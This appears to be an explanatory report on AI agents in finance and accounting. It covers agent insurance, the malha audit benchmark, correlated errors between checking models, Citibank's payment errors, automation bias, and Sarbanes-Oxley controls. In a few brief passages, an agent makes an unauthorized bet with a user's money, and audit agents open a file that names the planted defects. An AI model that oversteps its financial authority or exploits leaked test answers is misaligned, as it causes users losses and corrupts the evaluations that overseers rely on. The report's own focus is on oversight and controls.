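In the Fortune article *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it all when the agent makes an unauthorized bet. Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the user.

According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US users who give an agent their credentials are generally responsible to their bank for what the agent does. A business is usually bound even by an unauthorized payment order if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. The law is unsettled on whether the agent's provider owes the user anything, and the answer depends on what the user asked for and what records exist.

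The article covers a proposal for filling this gap, the Agentic Risk Standard, which *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. In the paper's example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. An underwriter, acting as insurer, charges Andy a $0.20 premium and asks the agent's provider to deposit $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the $10 and the policy covers the full amount, Andy gets back the fee and the $10, of which $1 comes from the deposit and $9 from the underwriter. If Andy declines the cover or the provider refuses to pay the deposit, the exchange can go ahead only after Andy accepts the whole risk.

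At these prices the underwriter breaks even if one exchange in 45 ends in a total loss. It needs to know the real failure rate to set a premium, and Hua and colleagues regard estimating it as the main obstacle. They simulated 5,000 jobs with invented failure rates averaging 15%. When the premium equaled the expected loss, the cover reduced users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. A 10% markup kept it solvent. With a 100% markup, far fewer users bought cover, and losses fell by only 24%. These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit to users because they don't subtract the premiums users paid.

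A payout also requires a clear test of whether the agent failed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) suggests comparing the payment with a cap or list of recipients registered in advance, so that nobody has to work out what the agent intended, and uses Lobstar Wilde's transfer as an example. But Pash had told the agent to do whatever it wanted, so without a cap he would have had trouble showing that the transfer broke any term. This kind of insurance would also do little for a company in Arthur's position, which would have to restore a missing record before it could calculate any loss.

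The more serious objection is that agents' failures may not be independent. Insurance works when many customers' premiums cover the losses of a few, but Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a fault in one widely used model could hit many insured companies at once. If the underwriter collects $2,000 in premiums on 10,000 exchanges like Andy's and 1% end in a total loss, it pays out $900. If a faulty update to the model used in all of them raises the loss rate to 5%, the underwriter pays out $4,500. Signing up more customers who use the same model would only increase its loss. Hua and colleagues drew each failure separately, so their simulation doesn't test this case.

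*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends reinsurance or lower limits on cover for financial work, which would protect the underwriter but leave users with more of the risk. It also warns that full cover gives providers less reason to invest in safety. The deposit and the escrowed fee restore some of that incentive, since the provider in Andy's case would lose $3 if the exchange failed. With the same $1 deposit and $2 fee, the provider would still risk only $3 on a $10,000 exchange, so the deposit would have to grow with the amount the agent controls.

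## The malha experiment: fixed rules against AI agents as checkers

Companies can also use AI agents to look for mistakes in books prepared by someone else. A checking agent can miss an error or report one that isn't there, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) describes malha, a test that uses the penalties in Brazilian tax law to calculate the cost of each in reais (R$). Fixed rules did better than AI agents in most of the paper's comparisons, though the rules had some advantages they wouldn't have in a real company.

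### How malha prices an audit

A program invents a company and a full year of its records, including invoices, journal entries, monthly trial balances and digital filings for the tax authority. It then plants 15 kinds of defect. Fixed rules can in principle find 11 of them, such as a duplicated posting or an unbalanced entry. The other four, called substantive, depend on what a transaction really was, such as a private expense recorded as a business one. After planting a defect, the program usually recalculates all the later totals, so an agent can't find a private expense just by looking for totals that disagree.

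To report a defect, the agent must name its kind and cite the record where it occurs. Scoring software checks the citation and recomputes the evidence from the documents instead of relying on the agent's explanation. The loss for each audit is:

**L = Σ E(d) + c × n**

Here E(d) is the expected cost of missing defect d, c is the cost of a false alarm and n is the number of false alarms. E(d) is summed over all missed defects. For a substantive defect, E(d) = p × (1 + 0.75) × v, where p is the chance of a tax audit, v is the amount involved and 0.75 is the penalty as a fraction of v.

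If an agent misses a substantive defect of R$40,000 and the chance of an audit is 15%, the expected cost is 0.15 × 1.75 × R$40,000 = R$10,500. At R$250 of staff time per false alarm, 42 false alarms would cost the same amount. The 15% and the R$250 are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. With a 5% chance of an audit, the expected cost of missing the same defect equals that of only 14 false alarms.

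The law bases the penalty for some formal defects on revenue instead. Missing a layout error costs 0.5% of annual revenue, or R$50,000 for a company with revenue of R$10 million. That is nearly five times the expected cost of the R$40,000 defect, although investors would hardly care about the layout of a tax file. These penalties favor fixed rules, which are good at finding layout errors.

### Agents that had the rules as a tool

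The first study used 30 companies, each with one defect that the rules could find and one substantive defect. Two agents, listed under codenames, audited every company three times, with up to 60 tool calls per audit.

| Approach | Average loss per audit |
|---|---|
| Report every kind of defect, citing no records | R$28,110 |
| Report nothing | R$24,360 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | R$13,955 |
| gemini-hydrogen | R$12,331 |
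| Fixed rules | R$9,140 |
| Fixed rules plus gemini-hydrogen's findings | R$5,073 |

The gap between gemini-hydrogen and the rules could be due to chance, but deepseek-v4-pro was clearly worse. The rules caught 28 of the 30 defects they were built for and none of the substantive ones, which needed judgment. Gemini-hydrogen found 58% of each kind and raised no false alarms. It lost R$7,099 per audit on the defects the rules were built for and R$4,723 on the substantive ones.

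Both agents had the same rules available as a tool, and their instructions mentioned it. But in 38% to 42% of audits, the agents kept exploring the records until they ran out of tool calls and reported nothing. A company can avoid this by having ordinary software run the rules before the agent starts, without using the agent's tool calls, and report the results whatever the agent does next. Adding gemini-hydrogen's findings to the rules' findings cut the loss by 44% compared with the rules alone. Theodoro and Theodoro calculated this by merging the results of finished audits.

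A mistake in the set-up makes that last figure doubtful. The agents could open a file that named the kinds of planted defects, and they had opened it in most of the audits that the authors later inspected. For another model, blocking access to the file raised the average loss from R$23,987 to R$35,155 on a different set of companies. The agents in the first study failed to beat the rules even with this help, and they might have found far fewer substantive defects without it.

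Fixed checks did just as well on real US filings. For *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a rule engine had found a reported number that conflicted with related figures. Each system had to give the reported number and the expected one. Fixed checks alone got 86.7% right, while a single agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 68.6%, even though it could use the checks as tools. A team of three such agents got 87.7%.

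The team's software did not let an agent finish normally until it had run the required checks. Removing this requirement made no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered the score by 3.3 percentage points with GPT-6.1-sol. Removing the checks themselves lowered the scores by 27 and 60 points, respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a rule engine had found every case in the set. It also can't measure false alarms, since the set contains no correct filings.

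### Better rules and better reading

For a second study, Theodoro and Theodoro rebuilt malha so that the rules always ran first. They gave the agents a searchable database and added scanned documents with three levels of image noise. Some new defects were visible only on a scan, such as leisure items on a business travel receipt.

The agents did badly at first, partly because one tool's description didn't match its software, and 228 of 243 calls to it failed. After the authors fixed this and two other faults, the best agent's average loss was R$5,699 on clean scans, compared with R$15,719 for the original rules.

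The malha experiment then also tested an improved set of rules, which was combined with software that extracts text from scans and included four new rules, one of which compares a document's date with the month in which the company recorded it. The improved rules beat every agent at every noise level.

| | Clean scans | Mild noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rules | R$108 | R$1,858 | R$4,937 |
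| Best agent | R$5,699 | R$6,447 | R$5,986 |

Only the gap under heavy noise is small enough to be due to chance. But no company should expect a loss as low as R$108 from its own rules. The authors wrote the new rules after seeing which defects the earlier systems had missed in these same companies, and the rules match keywords from the same list the defect generator uses.

The third study used 60 new companies with 20 scans each. In the second study, companies with more scan defects also had slightly more scans, which could have given an agent a clue. When every company had the same number of scans, two earlier findings did not replicate, and the authors retracted them as general claims. One was that, on noisy scans, an agent looking at page images does better than simple rules with ordinary text extraction. The other was that it does better than the same model reading extracted text.

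| Approach, with heavy scan noise | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Original rules | R$12,768 |
| Original rules, then an agent that sees the pages | R$7,458 |
| Stronger rules with ordinary text extraction | R$4,514 |
| Stronger rules, then an agent that sees the pages | R$3,835 |
| Stronger rules, after software straightens and cleans the scans | R$2,059 |
| Stronger rules, after an AI model transcribes each page | R$682 |

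The cheapest approach used a model only to transcribe. The rules then found 121 of 123 defects in the model's text, as many as they found on clean scans. Transcription cost about one US cent per company, compared with about 4.5 cents for the agent that worked after the stronger rules. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) reports a similar pattern in German IT-security audits, where models extracted information well but lacked the precision to apply the certification rules.

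The malha comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transcription, because the agent saw smaller images and had only 25 tool calls. The third study's plan, fixed in advance, required the scoring software to confirm every planted defect, but the software missed two of the 123. The authors therefore treat all results from these 60 companies as exploratory. The study tested only one inexpensive model with one prompt.

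None of the three studies included a human accountant for comparison, and all the companies were invented. Real scans may be harder to transcribe than pages with artificial noise.

### What a false alarm costs

When the agent worked after the stronger rules, it lowered the average loss by R$679, from R$4,514 to R$3,835. The average fell because the agent saved a lot of money at a few companies. It reduced the loss at nine of the 60 companies, increased it at 45 and made no difference at six. Overall, it found nine more defects and raised 123 more false alarms, or about 14 for each additional defect.

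At R$250 each, the 123 extra false alarms cost R$30,750. The average saving of R$679 across 60 companies is about R$40,700 in total, so catching the nine defects must have saved about R$71,500. Dividing that by 123 gives a break-even price of R$581 per false alarm. At R$1,500, a price also considered in the paper, adding the agent would increase the average loss by R$1,883.

The agent's instructions may have caused some of these false alarms by stating that a rejected finding carries no penalty. Nobody checked the false alarms by hand, and some may have been reasonable questions about unrealistic records.

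The formula also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful. A reviewer who gets 14 false alarms for every real defect may start dismissing alarms unread, as Citigroup's trader did with the soft warnings. A false alarm could then do much more harm than wasting the reviewer's time, because it makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next real error.

### The date format that favored the agent

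Theodoro and Theodoro also tested the rules and the agent on evidence that doesn't match the rules' keywords. They reworded four kinds of defect in 30 more companies and used clean scans. This time the agent's average loss was R$7,912, about half the R$15,426 for the stronger rules.

The agent's whole advantage came from the date format on delivery stamps. The stamps now gave the month as a word, but the rules recognized only dates with slashes, so they found none of these 15 defects. The agent found all 15. On the three kinds of defect with new descriptions, the agent found only 20 of 45, and 14 of those were leisure receipts involving little money. Without the delivery stamps, the rules come out ahead by R$927, which could be due to chance.

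Adding a second date format to the rules would presumably remove the agent's advantage, though the experiment did not test this. The paper correctly notes that the result doesn't show an agent understanding meaning that rules miss. But suppliers change their invoices, and a company can't write rules for every format in advance, so the agent's flexibility was useful here even if the task was simple.

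The rules also gave no warning when they failed to read the dates. A safer rule would flag an unreadable date and pass the document to an agent or a person. The company would then pay for the agent's work, and deal with its false alarms, only on documents that the rules couldn't handle.

### Correct accounts that models flag as wrong

A checker also has to avoid flagging correct accounts. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested AI models on this with simplified financial statements from 43 large US companies. The models saw each company's correct statements and 62 versions in which Panda had changed one number. Every model got the same checklist of sums to verify.

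| System | Errors found | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. Seven of them flagged every statement, so their perfect score for finding errors doesn't show that they can tell incorrect statements from correct ones.

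The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified statement left out the other assets that made up the difference. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were of this general kind. The checklist may have contributed to them, because it included a check that those three items add up to total current assets. Panda has written a prompt that warns about missing items but has not yet compared the models using it.

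Fixed rules can make the same mistake. Panda's rules missed nearly half of the errors because they checked only 15 relationships. When extended to 30, they found every error but also flagged every correct statement. A company that checks its own full ledger should have fewer such problems, since no items are missing.

Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score partly because some of the changed numbers had decimals that made them easy to spot, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded those numbers, the model found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly flagged every correct statement, so a company should retest its checker whenever it changes models.

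### Using one model to check another

A company might hope to catch an agent's mistakes by having a second model review its work. Two models can make the same mistake, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did with the lease in APEX-Accounting. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens by having pairs of models judge the same true and false statements. If two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept it is:

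**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

The symbol ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. Suppose one model wrongly approves 10% of bad journal entries and another approves 5%. If their errors were independent, five of 1,000 bad entries would get past both. In one set of measurements, based on models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family, which would let about 29 bad entries through, and 0.26 for models from different families, which would let about 22 through.

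The second model still helps, since the better one alone would let 50 through. Its accuracy matters more than who made it. In the measurements, switching to another family changed the rate of shared mistakes by one percentage point or less, and with one of the two methods it made the rate slightly worse.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so agreement between the best models may be weaker evidence than it seems.

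Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A company could ask each model whether a purchase is equipment and, separately, whether it is not equipment. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have certainly made a mistake together. But the check can't catch a shared mistake when each model's two answers are consistent. If both models wrongly say that a freight bill is equipment, and answer no when asked whether it is not equipment, the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

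## Citibank's payments and a field study: how well people review

People who check the same transaction can make the same mistake, as two AI models can. On August 11, 2020, three people at Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, approved what they thought was an interest payment of about $7.8 million to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. The bank also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money. In April 2024, two Citigroup employees let through a credit of $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280. People made these errors, and companies rely on the same kind of approval to catch AI agents' errors.

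### Three approvals of the Revlon payment

Citibank collected Revlon's payments on a $1.8 billion loan and passed them to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest accrued so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022). Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

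Flexcube wired every payment out of the bank unless staff suppressed it by entering the wash account in three fields, labeled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. They filled in only PRINCIPAL. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the resulting screen clearly showed that the user had directed the principal to an internal ledger account. Anyone comparing that screen with the instruction to send the principal to the wash account would have seen a match.

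Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review the payment. The first, who worked for a contractor, entered it between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and emailed a manager that the principal was going to the wash account. The manager looked at the transaction, came to the same conclusion and emailed it to a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, who gave the final approval. All three wrongly believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account, contrary to Citibank's manual.

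The reviewers shared that belief, so the second and third reviews could not catch the error, and a fourth reviewer who held it would not have helped. Each email also gave the next person the conclusion before they had looked for themselves.

Citibank could have caught the error without relying on anyone to understand the screen. Revlon had sent the money for the interest payments at 4:54 p.m. Citibank's software could have compared that amount with the roughly $902 million it was about to send, which was more than 100 times as much. A hard limit that blocked any payment to the lenders above what Revlon had sent would have stopped the transfer.

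### Two years in court

Citibank found the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Revlon's finances were so poor that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so lenders would get far more by keeping the money than by selling their share of the loan. Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused and kept more than $500 million.

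In February 2021 a trial court let the lenders keep the money. Under a New York rule called discharge for value, a lender may sometimes keep a mistaken repayment of a debt it is owed. The appeals court threw out that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. Most of the lenders had authorized a lawsuit over the loan shortly before the payment. The complaint, filed about 20 hours after the money arrived, alleged that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion, and a company in that condition was unlikely to repay a large loan early.

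The last ten holdouts agreed in December 2022 to return the remaining $504 million, Bloomberg News reported. Citibank had been without that money for about 28 months. It might have lost the case if the loan had already been due.

The trial judge suggested that, before each payment, the bank tell lenders the exact amount and whether it included any principal, and warn them that any excess was an error (Faegre Drinker, 2021). This would make it much harder for a recipient to claim not to have noticed a mistaken payment, though it would not prevent one. A company whose AI agent pays suppliers could send similar notices, provided the amounts come from the approved invoices and not from the agent's payment file.

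### The $81 trillion credit

The 2024 error began with four payments totaling $280 for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. A sanctions check blocked them in March. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. This account comes from a Financial Times report that The Irish Times published as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

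A second employee checked the transaction and approved it for processing the next morning. About 90 minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed something wrong with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later.

| | Revlon's lenders, 2020 | Escrow account, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended payment | about $7.8 million | $280 |
| Actual payment or credit | about $902 million | $81 trillion |
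| People who missed the error before it went through | three | two |
| Problem with the screen | one completed field looked sufficient | zeros already in the amount field |
| When someone noticed | the next day | about 90 minutes after posting |
| Whether money left the bank | yes | no |
| Time to undo it | about 28 months for the last $504 million | several hours |

The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two. An extra $81 trillion is harder to overlook in account balances than on an entry screen. The error was also much easier to reverse than the Revlon payment because the entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts.

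Citigroup said its detective controls found the error promptly and would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank. That is plausible, but a hard limit at almost any amount would have rejected the entry before anyone had to look at it. A limit on the total would likewise have rejected Citigroup's mistaken share sale in 2022.

According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. In each case, it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and risk managers considered near misses of this size unusual, but banks don't have to report them, so nobody can compare Citigroup with its competitors. The numbers also don't show how often reviewers catch an error before it goes through.

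### Accountants who work with AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied how accountants use AI in their ordinary work. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize companies that used one firm's AI accounting software. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the earlier working paper and the universities' summaries.

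Accountants who used AI closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner. That is about a third of the average close, which took about 21.6 days according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper. AI users also supported 55% more clients a week and spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. They moved some of that time to talking with clients and checking quality.

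Their ledgers were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts they used. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of software that might divide payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. Choi and Xie treat this detail and the faster close as signs of better reporting. But a detailed ledger can still be wrong, and more accounts give an agent more ways to misclassify a purchase.

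These comparisons also don't prove that AI caused the differences. Companies choose whether to use it, and a well-run company may be more likely both to adopt new software and to close its books on time. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and describe an experiment to address it by randomly assigning which accountants get AI help with tasks such as classifying transactions. In a pilot, accountants with AI worked faster and classified transactions more accurately. The pilot is better evidence of cause than the field data, but it doesn't cover the 7.5 days or the 12%.

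Higher accuracy doesn't show that people catch the AI's mistakes, either. Suppose an accountant working alone classifies 80 of 100 transactions correctly and the AI gets 90 right. If the accountant approves everything the AI suggests, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% even though the accountant has caught none of the AI's 10 mistakes.

Choi and Xie found signs of this. The software gives each suggestion a confidence score, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Murray reports that junior staff more often accepted suggestions even when the software had marked them as uncertain. The researchers were concerned that accountants in general "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" on uncertain transactions, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Yet 62% of the accountants surveyed worried about AI errors, so awareness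 of the risk may not be enough to prevent this.

Accountants with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6% more for classifying transactions but 3% less for accruals, which need more judgment. Using it less for accruals seems sensible, since accruals and schedules were the hardest tasks for nearly every model in APEX-Accounting.

A company could use confidence scores to send uncertain entries to senior staff, but this would miss errors that the agent scores with high confidence. For example, if an agent classifies freight bills as equipment and gives those entries high scores, none of them will reach a reviewer this way.

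### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on automated output. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An accountant makes the first kind of error by approving a wrong entry, and the second by accepting a reconciliation without noticing a missing bill.

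*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a task close to bookkeeping. In it, 2,784 people in the United States checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves so they could control which were wrong. They randomly varied whether participants had to supply a correction after flagging an error, whether the first three suggestions were right, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

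Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. Many approval systems have the same flaw, since approving takes one click while rejecting means finding the right account and writing an explanation. The bonus had no consistent effect, so paying reviewers for accuracy may not make up for a badly designed task.

People who were skeptical of AI also found errors more reliably than people who liked it. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task but could not assign them at random, so skeptics may differ in other ways. Still, a company may be making a mistake if it puts its most enthusiastic AI user in charge of checking the AI's work.

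Most of the participants were presumably not accountants, and professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four studies without the bias used experts doing tasks that fit their jobs, while many of the nine with it used online workers who had no stake in the result. Studies that found the bias among experts doing familiar work had much weaker evidence of it. But Citibank's staff were also doing their own jobs, and Choi and Xie's accountants were working on real clients' books.

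Some experts may trust AI most where it is least reliable. Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois's business school, describes research in which accountants and auditors were more likely to trust advice from an algorithm that learns than from a fixed one, especially when the situation was hard to predict.

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the US public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point received advice from an AI system. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to a wrong answer because of the AI's advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people miss something the AI left out. Its results are consistent with those of Beck and colleagues, because a reviewer can reject good suggestions and still accept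 some bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Asking an agent to explain its entries may not solve the problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. But research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify. For example, a link to the invoice line that names the item lets a reviewer check the entry in seconds, while "This is equipment because the supplier sells trucks" only sounds reasonable.

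### Confident executives

In an August 2026 survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached outside audiences or board members. Workiva, which sells software for company reporting, ran the survey and published the results in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). It polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals on several continents, including 847 top executives, and separately polled 367 institutional investors.

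According to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, the confidence question was about AI output in an annual report, and 45% of executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. Since that 84% and the 26% add up to 110%, at least 10% of the executives must be counted in both figures.

That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an executive may know of one wrong number in a board presentation and still think the AI is usually right. The 26% is the share of people who knew of at least one such error, not the share of reports that contained one. It could include trivial mistakes, and it leaves out errors that internal audit never found. Workiva benefits if companies think they need better controls on AI, but that doesn't make the answers wrong.

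Top executives were more confident than the people doing the work, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026). If those executives also decide how much review to pay for, their companies may get too little.

The wording of such questions matters. In another survey of finance chiefs, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 55% mostly or completely trusted AI to deliver accurate data, and the other 45% trusted it somewhat or slightly. But 86% said their teams had encountered inaccurate or made-up data while using AI for finance. That figure is much higher than Workiva's 26%, presumably because it includes errors that somebody caught before they went further.

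### Making a review more than a click

A reviewer is more likely to catch an agent's error by checking its work against evidence that does not come from the agent. For a payment, this could be the amount received, the supplier's statement or the bank balance. For a classification, the reviewer can read the invoice and choose an account before seeing the agent's choice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that making people decide first reduces over-reliance.

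Hiding the agent's answers from the reviewer can make a large difference even with a small sample. Suppose the hypothetical distributor's agent misposts 5% of freight bills, and a reviewer classifies 60 bills chosen at random. If the reviewer doesn't see the agent's answers and is always right, the chance of finding no errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the reviewer sees the answers first and so misses half of the errors, the chance rises to 0.975⁶⁰, or about 22%. Either review takes two hours at two minutes a bill.

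Reviewing every bill this carefully would remove most of the benefit of having an agent, so the company has to choose which items a person reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping case-by-case approval for items above a certain value and having people monitor exceptions and overall results for the rest. The number of items each reviewer has to approve depends on where the company sets this sign-off threshold.

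The approval screen should show what will happen, in words and totals that the reviewer can check without knowing the software. Citibank's approvers saw which account was in the PRINCIPAL field. A line stating that $902 million was about to leave the bank would have been much harder to misread. For a ledger entry, the screen could show the change in profit and the month's running total for the account. Rejecting an entry should take no more effort than approving it, so the reviewer should be able to send it back without first working out the correct entry.

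Reviewers also need time to look things up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports mixed earlier findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In accounting, the more basic problem is that nobody can read a contract in five seconds. If Choi and Xie's AI users had worked the same hours as other accountants, supporting 55% more clients would have left them 35% less time for each. Part of that saving comes from typing less, but a company should check that none of it comes from reading less.

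A company can test its reviewers before it relies on them. It could copy 100 entries from a month that an accountant has already checked, put errors in 20 of them, and add all 100 to a practice queue. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that such a test must also count how often people leave correct output alone, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, as some models did in FINVERBENCH. A reviewer who approved everything would be right about 80 of the 100 entries but miss every error.

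## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to accounting agents

Companies listed in the United States also have a legal duty to check an AI agent's entries. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to hold executives responsible for their companies' accounts and the controls over them. The act applies to everything in the accounts, including entries that an agent posted, although it does not mention AI.

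### What sections 302 and 404 require

Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify with each annual and quarterly report that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, that they designed them or supervised their design, and that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses. Under section 906, an executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

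The words "to their knowledge" protect an executive who did not know about an error, so an agent's wrong entry does not by itself make the certification false. Ignorance is a weaker defense for the statements about controls, because an executive who never asked what an agent can post will find it hard to claim they supervised the design of the controls around it.

The company must also disclose any change during the quarter that has materially affected its internal control, or is reasonably likely to. Assigning an agent to post accruals could be such a change, and so could replacing the model it runs on.

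Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether internal control over financial reporting was effective at year-end. Management cannot call it effective if there is any material weakness, a control failure that could let a material misstatement through. At larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls, though the law exempts many smaller and newly listed companies. The controls must give reasonable assurance, which the law defines as enough to satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. An agent, like a clerk, may therefore make some errors if other controls catch the material ones.

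Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for these audits, the auditor first works out which balances could be materially wrong and how, then tests the controls that address those risks. For each control, the auditor checks whether the design would work and whether the control operated as designed.

### Who answers for an agent's entry

The company and its executives are responsible for an agent's entry, just as they would be for a clerk's. On December 3, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on using AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence", in financial reporting. According to a Chinese-language summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl wrote that management stays responsible for the accounts and the controls and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. A company may be able to sue the supplier for its losses, but it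 would still have to correct its accounts.

Hohl wants more human review while a system's reliability is unproven, and accepts that companies may later stop checking each output in real time. Even then, management has to oversee the system's design, use, output and monitoring. Hohl noted a year earlier, in remarks reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, that staff statements like this one have no legal force. They still indicate how the people who review companies' filings read the existing rules.

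A company can easily lose track of who is responsible for an AI accounting tool. In *When AI Writes the Number* (2026), Shreyas Sampath, a manager at a Big Four firm, describes a common pattern in which the auditor asks who monitors the tool that proposes accruals, finance names the IT department, and IT names the supplier. The executive who signed the certification then has nobody who can explain the number. Sampath wants finance to be responsible for the settings that determine whether an amount is right, such as what counts as a reasonable accrual, because IT staff can't judge that.

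### An accrual agent at year-end

Suppose the distributor is listed in the United States. On December 31, it has not yet received bills for some loads that carriers have delivered, and the true cost of those deliveries is $900,000. An AI agent reads the contracts and past bills, estimates each cost, then debits freight expense and credits accrued liabilities. A correct accrual would equal 22.5% of the company's $4 million profit, so an estimate 20% too low would overstate profit by 4.5%.

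The company first has to decide whether the agent falls within its internal controls. Under the test in Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), it does if it records transactions, helps to perform a control or can affect a significant account. This agent qualifies because it records transactions and can affect a significant account. A chatbot that only summarizes accounting policy for staff might not.

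The amount of evidence a company needs about the agent depends on how much it relies on the agent. COSO, a group sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, publishes the control framework that most US-listed companies use for section 404. Under COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), management "relies" on AI when the AI's output is part of its evidence that a control works. The company is relying on the agent if a controller approves the freight accrual after reading only the agent's summary, but not if the controller recalculates a sample from the contracts. In the second case, the company may need less evidence about the agent. The agent is still subject to the controls in both cases because the entry is in the accounts.

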